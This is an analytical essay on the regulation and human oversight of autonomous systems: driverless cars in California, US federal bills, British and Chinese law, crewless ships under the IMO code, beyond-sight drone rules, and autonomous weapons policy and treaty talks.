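California requires a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy a driverless car, and the Public Utilities Commission separately licenses companies to carry passengers. The DMV can attach conditions to a permit, such as limits on roads or weather, and can suspend it without proving that the vehicle is defective. The company then has to persuade the DMV that the problem is solved, as Waymo must now do before its driverless cars can return to California freeways.

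San Francisco can't suspend a driverless car company's permit, even when the company's stopped cars are blocking the city's fire engines. The city can object, send evidence to the state and hold hearings.

California police used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer from July 2026, and the manufacturer must report it to the DMV. The law also requires a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and lets officials direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area. DMV regulations issued in April 2026 implement the law. An order to avoid an area might have kept more cars from entering the part of San Francisco affected by the power cut, but it would not have moved those already stuck at dark junctions.

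### Two bills in Congress

Headlines have misreported committee votes on a national framework for driverless vehicles as passage by Congress or the House of Representatives.

The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) covers automated vehicles generally. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on 5 February 2026, and it advanced five days later by 12 votes to 11. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* attributes the vote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Land Line's *Truckers’ right to repair, AVs on lawmakers’ radar* (2026) attributes it to that committee's subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade. Land Line must be correct, because the full committee has more than 50 members.

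The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) is a five-year, $580 billion transport bill with a chapter on driverless trucks. The headline of Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) is misleading, because the article reports only that the House transport committee approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. It adds that the Energy and Commerce Committee had advanced part of its own transport package without any major provisions on driverless vehicles. These votes are the latest recorded steps for both bills, which would each still have to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president.

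The truck bill would first give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard. A manufacturer would then certify that its ADS met the standard, using a safety case to show that the truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* lists requirements for the case, including a hazard analysis, a cybersecurity plan, and the ability to recognise school buses and emergency vehicles. Driverless trucks could use cab-mounted beacons when they break down. A person would have to be on board any truck carrying placarded hazardous materials and any vehicle carrying mainly children.

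The bill would also require remote staff who perform the driving task, or stand ready to take it over, to hold a commercial driver's licence and work in the United States or one of its territories. FreightWaves includes remote assistants in this group if they perform the driving task, but under SAE International's definitions, an assistant who only answers questions does not. The final wording could therefore determine whether the rule covers most remote staff or hardly any. The rule would not affect Waymo's agents in the Philippines, because they help taxis and the bill concerns commercial trucks and buses.

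UN negotiators are at an earlier stage. A British proposal from October 2026 distinguishes remote assistance and remote driving from monitoring a fleet and remotely disabling an ADS. Under the proposal, negotiators would first agree on definitions and then possibly write requirements for how an ADS must behave when the remote help it expects doesn't arrive. San Francisco's power cut is a good reason to start with those requirements.

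### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval with permits. A vehicle must first meet the technical rules for its type, and Gardner expects Britain to rely largely on the UN regulation for these. It then needs government authorisation as a self-driving vehicle, and a named company, the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. A service with nobody on board who could take over also needs a licensed operator. The government can suspend an authorisation or change its conditions once the vehicle is in use.

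The Act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the authorities, or to give them safety information that is false or misleading. This offence would cover conduct like Cruise's after the 2023 crash. American authorities did punish Cruise, but mostly under general reporting rules.

Most of the British system still depends on detailed regulations. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles* (2026), published in June, contains draft principles for deciding how safe a self-driving vehicle must be. Ministers said in 2025 that they aimed to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

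China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard covers cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. New types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028. If the person on standby in a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the automated driving system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition and be able to change lanes to do so. This is more demanding than allowing the vehicle to stop wherever it is. China's representative told the UN group in January that the national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed requirements.

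### Who takes over the driver's duties

A human driver has two kinds of legal responsibility. Under traffic law, she can lose her licence or go to prison for driving dangerously. Under civil law, she or her insurer may have to compensate the people she injures. A country can transfer one of these responsibilities to a company and leave the other unchanged.

British law addresses both criminal liability and compensation. While an authorised automated driving system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but must still take over when properly requested and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A 2018 Act requires the insurer to compensate victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove in court that a neural network was defective.

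In the United States, state rather than national law decides who counts as the driver of an empty car, and compensation usually depends on ordinary rules about negligence and defective products. The BUILD America 250 Act would give the manufacturer of a Level 4 or Level 5 truck the duties of a human driver for the real-time driving task. Another clause leaves existing liability rules and defences unchanged, so the Act would not settle who pays after a crash. FreightWaves expects juries to keep deciding such cases.

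In China, much of the law on responsibility is still local. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, make the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle liable when the vehicle is at fault in an accident. The owner or manager can then recover damages from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

The UN rules leave these questions to national law, though a change under discussion could make them harder to answer. Britain and its vehicle approval agency have considered letting suppliers get approval for an automated driving system (ADS) separately from the vehicle that carries it. One review could then serve several car makers, but the British paper warns that suppliers might withhold information from car makers and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, if a misaligned lidar caused a crash in a vehicle with a well-designed ADS, the supplier and the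 car maker could blame each other.

### Whether companies should certify themselves

If driverless cars are safer, delaying their approval means more people are injured in crashes. By Waymo's own benchmark, its fleet avoided 841 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about 3.1 per million miles. At that rate, holding back a similar fleet that would have driven 200 million miles a year would result in about 620 additional injury crashes for each year of review. The least favourable benchmark discussed earlier would lower this estimate to about 180.

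This argument works for a fleet with Waymo's record. A new company has no such record, and a review is meant to find out whether the company deserves the same confidence. Self-certification gives careful and careless developers the same access to the road, at least until crashes or complaints accumulate.

Marc Scribner, an analyst at the Reason Foundation, supports flexible rules that let each manufacturer make its own safety case. He told Reason, which the foundation publishes, that nobody yet agrees on a suitable performance standard for an automated driving system or on how to test it. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA (2026)).

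Scribner's point supports using safety cases but gives little reason to let manufacturers judge their own. Without an agreed test, much depends on who reviews the safety case and whether that person can reject it. The truck bill would require a safety case but keep self-certification, so the Department of Transportation will have to decide in its standard how closely anyone outside the company examines the evidence. The UN text for the United States and similar countries offers a compromise in which a designated assessor could review the case without NHTSA becoming an approval authority.

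### Federal or state control

Manufacturers want one set of rules for the whole country. A truck driving from Texas to California crosses New Mexico and Arizona, and four different sets of requirements for its software would make little engineering sense. Don Burnette, who runs the driverless truck company Kodiak AI, welcomed the truck bill as a replacement for the patchwork of state laws. Honda and Tesla have praised the SELF DRIVE Act for similar reasons.

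The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states and cities from imposing even a partial ban on making an ADS, selling it or putting it into interstate use, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). This is federal preemption, in which national law displaces state law. A court would probably have to decide how much of California's permit system would survive. The DMV could argue that an order keeping cars off freeways regulates how a company operates, which is traditionally a matter for the states. Waymo could answer that the order partly bans its system.

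National rules for the design of an ADS are easy to defend, since the software is the same in every state. The case for national rules on operations is weaker, because flooding, school bus routes and roadwork layouts vary from place to place, and local officials usually learn about problems first. The Austin school district had video of cars passing its buses while the federal investigation was still beginning. If Congress removes the states' power to suspend a service without giving a federal agency an equally fast power, no public authority will be able to act as quickly as California did in November.

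### Who gets to see the data

The SELF DRIVE Act would create a national crash database. Manufacturers would have 30 days after a crash to report it, or 10 days after learning of it. Reports would cover crashes in which somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. A police report alone would no longer be enough. States could not require companies to send them the same data directly.

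Companies argue that this avoids duplicate work, spares them from reporting harmless bumps and makes confidential information less likely to leak through requests for state records. These are fair points about crash reports. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, objected that the bill requires no meaningful data recording beyond the collision reports NHTSA already collects, so the public still couldn't tell whether the cars are reducing deaths.

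The list of reportable crashes supports Mullin's position. Waymo reported no collisions in its recalls over school buses and freeway closures, so the incidents that led to them would not have entered the database. Most of the 1,593 long stops during San Francisco's power cut would not have entered it either. San Francisco still lacks the time and place of each stop, and publishing them would reveal little about how a company's software works.

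The UN rules require companies to report crashes and other events, including some failures of the ADS itself, but the reports go to authorities. A separate proposal for the official guide, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would make the vehicle's recorded data retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, so investigators could read it without the manufacturer's own tools. The interface would not by itself give researchers or the public access to the data.

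### Testing for a competent and careful driver

The British and UN rules both compare an ADS with a careful and competent human driver, but this comparison is difficult to make. In a 2022 report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and safer than the average driver.

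Suppose that tired, drunk and distracted people drive 20% of all miles and have half of the injury crashes. Everyone else then has half the crashes over 80% of the miles, so their rate is

0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625

or 62.5% of the average. A fleet that crashed 30% less often than the average driver would pass the third standard and fail the first. The 20% and the 50% are made up, and nobody knows the real numbers. Waymo's injury rate would pass in this example even on the least favourable benchmark, where it is 43% of the human rate. For a fleet whose advantage is smaller, the result would depend on the assumptions.

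The second standard doesn't work as a rate, because any large fleet will eventually cause an accident and so fail the standard, however good the fleet is.

The other approach is to describe how a competent driver behaves and check whether the ADS does at least as well. Guidance in an older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, does this for a car that cuts in ahead. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking at about 7.6 m/s². If the other car is 20 km/h slower, the model driver needs a gap of about 10 m to avoid a collision. An ADS that hits a car cutting in 12 m ahead at the same speed difference has performed worse than a competent driver.

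This can be tested precisely only where somebody has written the model. There is no standard reaction time, for example, for noticing that a police officer's instruction still applies after a lorry has hidden him from view. The model also starts when the danger appears, so it measures competence better than care. Waymo's comparison for the girl in Santa Monica had this limitation, because a careful driver might already have slowed down after seeing the queue of cars near a school.

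Regulators have chosen not to pick one method. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they interpret "competent and careful driver", could combine several approaches, and would not have to treat any one as better. This is reasonable while the methods are immature, but it also lets a company choose the comparison that makes its cars look best, unless the reviewer insists on seeing the others.

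Some safety advocates think matching today's drivers is too low a target. The European Transport Safety Council, commenting on a draft EU law, asked for a higher level of safety than recent accident data show for the same service or area. It warned that relying on old national averages could let road safety get worse. A valet-parking system, for instance, should have to beat recent figures for car parks, not a decades-old average for all driving.

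The two law commissions also discussed whether the risk should be fairly distributed, since an average can hide a danger to a small group such as road workers. A regulator could set a separate limit for each group, but small groups would usually be involved in too few crashes to show whether a fleet was meeting the limit.

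## Oversight of crewless ships, drones and autonomous weapons

Most rules for driverless cars assume that a car in trouble can stop within seconds. A large ship needs kilometres to stop, a drone that shuts off its motors falls, and a weapon may already be flying towards people when its operator loses contact with it. Regulators in these fields therefore have to decide who must be able to step in, and what the machine should do when nobody can contact it.

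### Ships have time but little help nearby

IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship 15 times its own length to stop with its engines in reverse, or 3 km for a ship 200 m long. But ships usually have early warning of a hazard. Two ships six nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 15 knots each, take 12 minutes to meet. That gives a person ashore plenty of time to intervene, though in a crowded strait they may have only two or three minutes.

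A crewless ship in mid-ocean has few bystanders nearby, but it depends on satellites for its link to shore and often for its position, and a repair crew may be days away. Near the coast, it shares the water with fishing boats and yachts, many of which carry no transmitter and give a weak radar echo.

Few crewless merchant ships are in service, so there is little public evidence of failures. Some of the clearest incidents involve naval prototypes, though they are weak evidence of how a cargo ship would behave. Reuters reported in August 2025 that in a US Navy test off California, one crewless boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck. In an earlier test, a crewless boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

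### A code built on goals

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code has applied since 1 July, on a voluntary basis, to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). It does not cover warships, and IMO has postponed the question of passenger ships.

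The code is goal-based, meaning it describes results and mostly leaves the method to the designer. For navigation, the goal is safety. One functional requirement under that goal is that people can override the navigation system from any place that controls navigation. The expected performance is that the override should be simple to use, independent of the system it overrides, and able to give a person control immediately.

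Morgan (2026) defends this approach in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, a commentary for the shipping site gCaptain, arguing that detailed technical rules could be obsolete before they became binding. That seems right, but the code gives no figure for "immediately" and sets no maximum failure rate. The overall standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", and the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, decides whether a design meets it. Owners can choose where to register their ships, so a lenient flag state could attract the weakest designs.

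Approval starts with a concept of operations, a document that describes what the ship will do, where, and with which people. The flag state reviews a preliminary design, then the results of tests and simulations, before it gives final approval. It can issue a provisional certificate that lets the ship start operating during the tests, for a set period and in a set area. A software update that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can trigger a new survey. This is a sensible precaution against faults like the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses, although a surveyor would still have to think of testing the right situation.

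The code also distinguishes a fault in one system from a threat to the whole ship. A crewless ship that loses one of its two radars is in a degraded state, but it can carry on if its operational envelope, the approved limits for the ship, allows sailing with one radar. If the second radar fails in fog, the ship leaves its envelope and must enter one of its planned fallback states. Anchoring might work near the coast but not in deep water. If no fallback state works, the company must use a contingency plan, such as warning nearby ships and sending a tug.

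### Remote operations centres and a master ashore

A remote operations centre is a place away from a ship where people can run some or all of the ship's functions. It needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators must meet at least the qualification standards in the international convention on seafarers' training. No public authority has set nearly as high a standard for the remote staff who assist driverless taxis.

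Much of the code's detail concerns the link between ship and shore:

- The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and the most important data should get through first if capacity falls.
- Only one location can control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore have to show which one it is.
- A failure at the centre must not put the ship in an unsafe state.
- If intruders compromise the centre, the ship should cut it off and enter a fallback state until a secure centre, or somebody aboard, can take control.

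A centre may run several ships, and the code sets no fixed number per operator. It calls for a manning document for each ship and an overall plan that every flag state involved has to approve. Under the code, adding a second ship may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the first approval. Any abnormal condition that affects more than one ship has to raise an alarm. San Francisco's power cut showed that one failure can affect many vehicles at once.

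A human master stays responsible for the ship and may work from a remote operations centre, but has to be aboard if anybody else is. IMO's safety committee reaffirmed this provision when it completed the text, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. Responsibility can pass from one master to another during a voyage, but only one master holds it at a time. The navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. A ship that loses contact ahead of a storm can therefore avoid other vessels and deviate within preset limits, but it can't adopt a new route by itself, so its fallback states matter a great deal.

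The master's ability to intervene, which Morgan describes as a hard condition, is only a recommendation for now because the code is voluntary. It is also harder to achieve than the wording suggests. The code expects crew and remote operators to be "always" ready to take over from autonomous functions, and to have ample time to understand the situation before they do. Both are possible in mid-ocean. But in a strait, three minutes from a collision, a master whose attention has drifted during hours of uneventful monitoring may have the legal power to intervene and no realistic chance of doing so. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", somebody who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

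The code keeps the 1972 international collision regulations, which require a proper lookout by sight and hearing and refer to the "ordinary practice of seamen". Engineers find that phrase as hard to turn into a test as "competent and careful driver".

The voluntary period is supposed to supply the missing experience. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that IMO plans to develop the binding version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. As a first step, the safety committee's next session is due to re-establish a working group and start on a framework for gathering experience. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the session's dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so the framework does not exist yet.

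It should settle who can see the results. Under the code, ships are to keep logs, including records of automated decisions, for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state and accident investigators on request. It would be a waste if only flag states and shipowners could read the evidence from six years of voluntary operation.

### How a drone avoids an aircraft its operator can't see

Drone pilots in most countries normally have to keep the aircraft in sight, partly so that they can watch for other air traffic. Deliveries and pipeline inspections are only practical if the drone can fly out of the pilot's sight, which regulators call flying beyond visual line of sight. The drone then needs detect-and-avoid equipment because the pilot can no longer watch for other traffic.

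Many crewed aircraft broadcast their position by radio, using a system called ADS-B Out, and a drone can pick up the signal with a small receiver. The drone needs radar, cameras or microphones, on board or on the ground, to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Its software then tracks the other aircraft, predicts how close it will come, and makes the drone turn, climb or descend if the gap will be too small.

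Suppose a drone flying at 20 m/s detects an aeroplane 2 km ahead, approaching at 60 m/s. They will meet in 25 seconds. If the software takes 5 seconds to confirm the detection and the drone then descends at 5 m/s for 15 seconds, it will be 75 m lower with 5 seconds to spare. That is roughly the vertical gap of 250 feet in a widely used industry standard. If the drone detects the aeroplane at only 1.5 km, they meet in under 19 seconds, before the drone has finished descending. Waiting ten seconds for a supervisor's approval would make the descent too late even at 2 km, so the software has to act alone.

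An aeroplane usually uses satellites to work out the position it broadcasts, and a drone usually finds its own position the same way, so one jammer can deprive the drone of both positions.

### When the link drops

A drone that loses contact with its operator usually follows a sequence programmed before take-off. It might continue for a few seconds while it tries to reconnect, then fly a set route home or to an emergency landing site. Continuing makes sense if the gap in coverage is short, but the operator can't steer the drone away from a rescue helicopter that has just arrived. Landing at once removes the danger to aircraft but may endanger people below. A small multirotor can also hover, but only until its battery runs out.

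A drone's plan for losing its control link should be predictable to others as well as safe for the drone. If air traffic controllers know that the drone will climb to a certain height and fly home, they can keep other aircraft away. But interference that blocks the control link may also block satellite positioning, and then the drone can't reliably follow the planned route. It has to navigate another way, such as by comparing camera images with a map, or land where it is.

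Publicly reported failures suggest that sensors deserve as much attention as the communications link. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed minutes apart at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Records from the NTSB's investigation showed that faulty lidar readings in light rain had caused the software to register the drones as landed and shut off their motors about 200 feet up. A recent software update had made the readings more vulnerable to rain. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, also minutes apart. These cases don't give an accident rate, but both show how aircraft with the same software can fail together.

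### The American and European drone rules

In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed its Part 108 rule, which would replace case-by-case permission for flights beyond visual line of sight with standing requirements for aircraft, operators and detect-and-avoid systems. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Congress gave the agency until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which had been under White House review since 10 July. The FAA had not published it by 3 December. A transport department official said the published text would be very close to what was already public (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

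The proposal would move responsibility from a pilot to a company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft, which would mostly fly themselves. Neither role would require an FAA pilot's licence.

Its most disputed part concerns who gives way. As Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains, the drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft, except in four situations:

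- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position.
- It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- Both are in the controlled airspace around busier airports.
- They are over the most densely populated kind of area.

AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the first round of comments addressed these provisions, and the FAA reopened comments on them for two weeks in early 2026. The rationale for the provisions is that a drone can't reliably yield to an aircraft it has no cheap way of detecting. But the pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would also struggle to yield to the drone. According to FAA guidance, a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to see, recognise and avoid another aircraft. At the closing speed in the earlier example, the pilot would have to spot the drone 1 km away, where a drone 1.5 m across looks about a sixth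 as wide as the full moon. Portable transmitters for crewed aircraft would be better than relying on the pilot's eyes, and the FAA asked for comments on them. AVweb also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

American pilots now need a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time. The proposal would let a flight coordinator oversee several. Suppose one person oversees 20 drones, and each needs 30 seconds of attention an hour. That person is busy for ten minutes an hour, so a drone that needs help will have to wait about one time in six. If a thunderstorm means all 20 need help at once, the last waits nearly ten minutes, which may be longer than its battery lasts. Requiring proof that every drone can land safely without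 human help therefore improves safety more than limiting the number of drones per person.

The European Union's rules have been in force for longer. Its main regulation, from 2019, sorts flights by risk. Flights in the open category need no prior authorisation, but the drone must stay within sight. Flights beyond sight usually fall into the specific category, where the operator normally submits a risk assessment to the national aviation authority. Operators usually score the danger to people on the ground from the drone's size and the population below, and the danger in the air from the chance of meeting crewed aircraft. They must provide stronger evidence as the combined risk rises. Flights in a third category, such as those carrying passengers, require certification much like that of crewed aviation.

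EU drone law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. It bars such operations from the open category but lets authorities approve them in the specific and certified categories. An operator who wants to fly without a pilot able to intervene therefore has to justify it beforehand.

### What a person decides before a weapon is activated

Opponents jam a weapon's communications and positioning, and they disguise its targets. Jamming is also a main reason armies want autonomy. A drone that can pick its own targets can keep attacking after it loses the communications link that a person would otherwise need to approve each strike.

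Before activation, a commander decides what kind of object the weapon may strike, in which area and for how long. After activation, the weapon's sensors and stored target profile determine which specific object it strikes, when and where. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles an area and dives onto a radar whose signal matches its profile, without a person choosing that particular radar.

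A commander's decision about where and when to use a weapon can greatly change the share of its targets that are civilian. Suppose a weapon recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In an area with 10 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, it would on average identify 9.5 tanks correctly and 0.2 civilian vehicles wrongly, so about 2% of its targets would be civilian. In an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the same weapon with the same test score would wrongly identify 10 civilian vehicles, and more than half of its targets would be civilian. A commander who judged the first area correctly could still be wrong two hours later if a column of refugees had driven into it.

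### Directive 3000.09 and meaningful human control

The US Department of Defense governs autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise that judgment entirely before launch, so the directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often say it does.

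The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and a design that keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits should end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including those that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, although a 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees about changes.

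Many other governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 popularised from 2013. It has no agreed definition, but the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. First, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Second, at least one person involved must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for the result. A person who approves each target after a two-second glance could fail both conditions, while a commander who sends a well-tested weapon into an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes might satisfy them. The conditions are useful because they show that having a person press a button doesn't guarantee control, but they are too abstract for a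 weapons inspector to apply.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that target people directly. A weapon that identifies people using a stored profile can't reliably distinguish an active fighter from one who is legally protected because they are wounded or trying to surrender. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would restrict the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the number of strikes. It would also allow their use only where no civilians are present, and require human supervisors to have time to intervene or switch the weapon off.

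### The result in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal status. The instrument could become a binding protocol or something weaker.

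UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The ICRC also cited a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. More states backed this call partly because a country can support negotiations without committing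 to a binding result soon.

### A new treaty or the existing law

International humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. An attacker must distinguish civilians from military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that these duties fall on people, so a commander who launches a weapon without good reason to think the attack will be lawful is already breaking the law. They add that a broad ban could cover missile defences that have protected ships for decades, and that better sensors might reduce civilian deaths. In addition, a treaty could restrain only the countries that comply with it.

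Supporters reply that the existing duties are too general to show a commander where the limits lie. The law sets no numerical limit on how long a weapon may search without a new human decision. Many states must review new weapons for legality, but they rarely publish the reviews, and outsiders can't check a government's judgement about a learned component if all they have is its assurance that the weapon passed. Supporters also argue that when software strikes the wrong target, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each plausibly blame another.

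The disagreement is mainly about whether a judgement made before launch can replace one made at the moment of attack. It plausibly can when a weapon searches open sea for ten minutes, but it is hard to see how it could when a weapon spends a day searching a city for people to attack. The case for specific limits on time, place and target therefore seems strong, whether or not a treaty sets them.

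The best argument against expecting too much from a treaty on autonomous weapons is that compliance would be hard to verify. A software change that no inspector could see from outside could allow a drone that had needed approval for every strike to attack without any. A treaty could still require states to keep records of each engagement, but an investigator would need a state's cooperation to read them. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines was easier to monitor because mines are physical objects that inspectors can count. Its history also shows that willing countries can leave a consensus forum and negotiate elsewhere, though without some major military powers.

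### How little is known about performance

Armies and manufacturers publish almost no independently checked figures on how often autonomous weapons strike the wrong target, so claims that error rates are high or low deserve caution. A UN expert panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone to hunt down retreating fighters, and that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not show that a drone had selected a person by itself or that such a strike had killed anybody, though many headlines presented the episode as the first autonomous killing. The manufacturer said that an operator chooses the target.

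In many drone systems used in Ukraine, a pilot picks a target and software guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the link. Because a person chose the target, these systems fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Video of the final approach doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the target, so reports from Ukraine also need to be read with care.

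The better-documented failures involve older air defences. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. The British inquiry found that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, that the Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working, and that the battery lacked links to units with a wider view. The soldiers operating the battery could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide, and nearly all their information came from the system that had misclassified the aircraft.

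### Who must be able to intervene, and when

| | Ships (IMO code) | Drones (US proposal) | Weapons (US directive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to intervene | The master, and the crew or remote operators on duty | A flight coordinator | Commanders and operators, to an "appropriate" level |
| When | Throughout the voyage | During the flight, though software avoids collisions | Before activation, and afterwards where the design allows |
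| If contact is lost | Planned fallback state if necessary | Pre-programmed route or landing | The weapon may continue within its set limits |
| Who answers for the result | The master and the shipping company | The operating company, through its supervisor | The people who authorise and use the weapon |
| Legal force in early December 2026 | Voluntary | Not final | Binding within the US military |

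The differences follow largely from time. A person can prevent an accident only if:

time available > time to notice + time to understand + link delay + time for the machine to respond

On the open sea, a master with 12 minutes to avoid a collision might need one minute to notice an alarm and four to understand it, and the ship might need five to turn clear. The drone in the earlier example had 25 seconds and needed 20 of them to respond, which left five for a human decision. A weapon may have no link to an operator. As the available time shrinks, people have to decide earlier, and they set limits for the system rather than decide about a particular collision or target.

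An earlier decision can be the better one. A company that grounds its drones before a storm has more control than a coordinator who watches 20 of them fly into it. But whoever decides early has to foresee the conditions, and should be held accountable for foreseeing them badly. Of the three, IMO's code has the strictest requirement to keep a named person in charge, so it carries the greatest risk that the person named can't act in time. The American weapons directive has the opposite weakness, because it allows early decisions without limiting how far ahead they can be made.

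Regulators could directly test whether human supervisors are able to intervene. A flag state could trigger surprise alarms in a ship simulator six hours into a quiet watch and count how often the master took effective control while a turn could still avoid a collision. The same test would work for a coordinator supervising 20 drones, or for an air-defence crew shown a mislabelled friendly aircraft.
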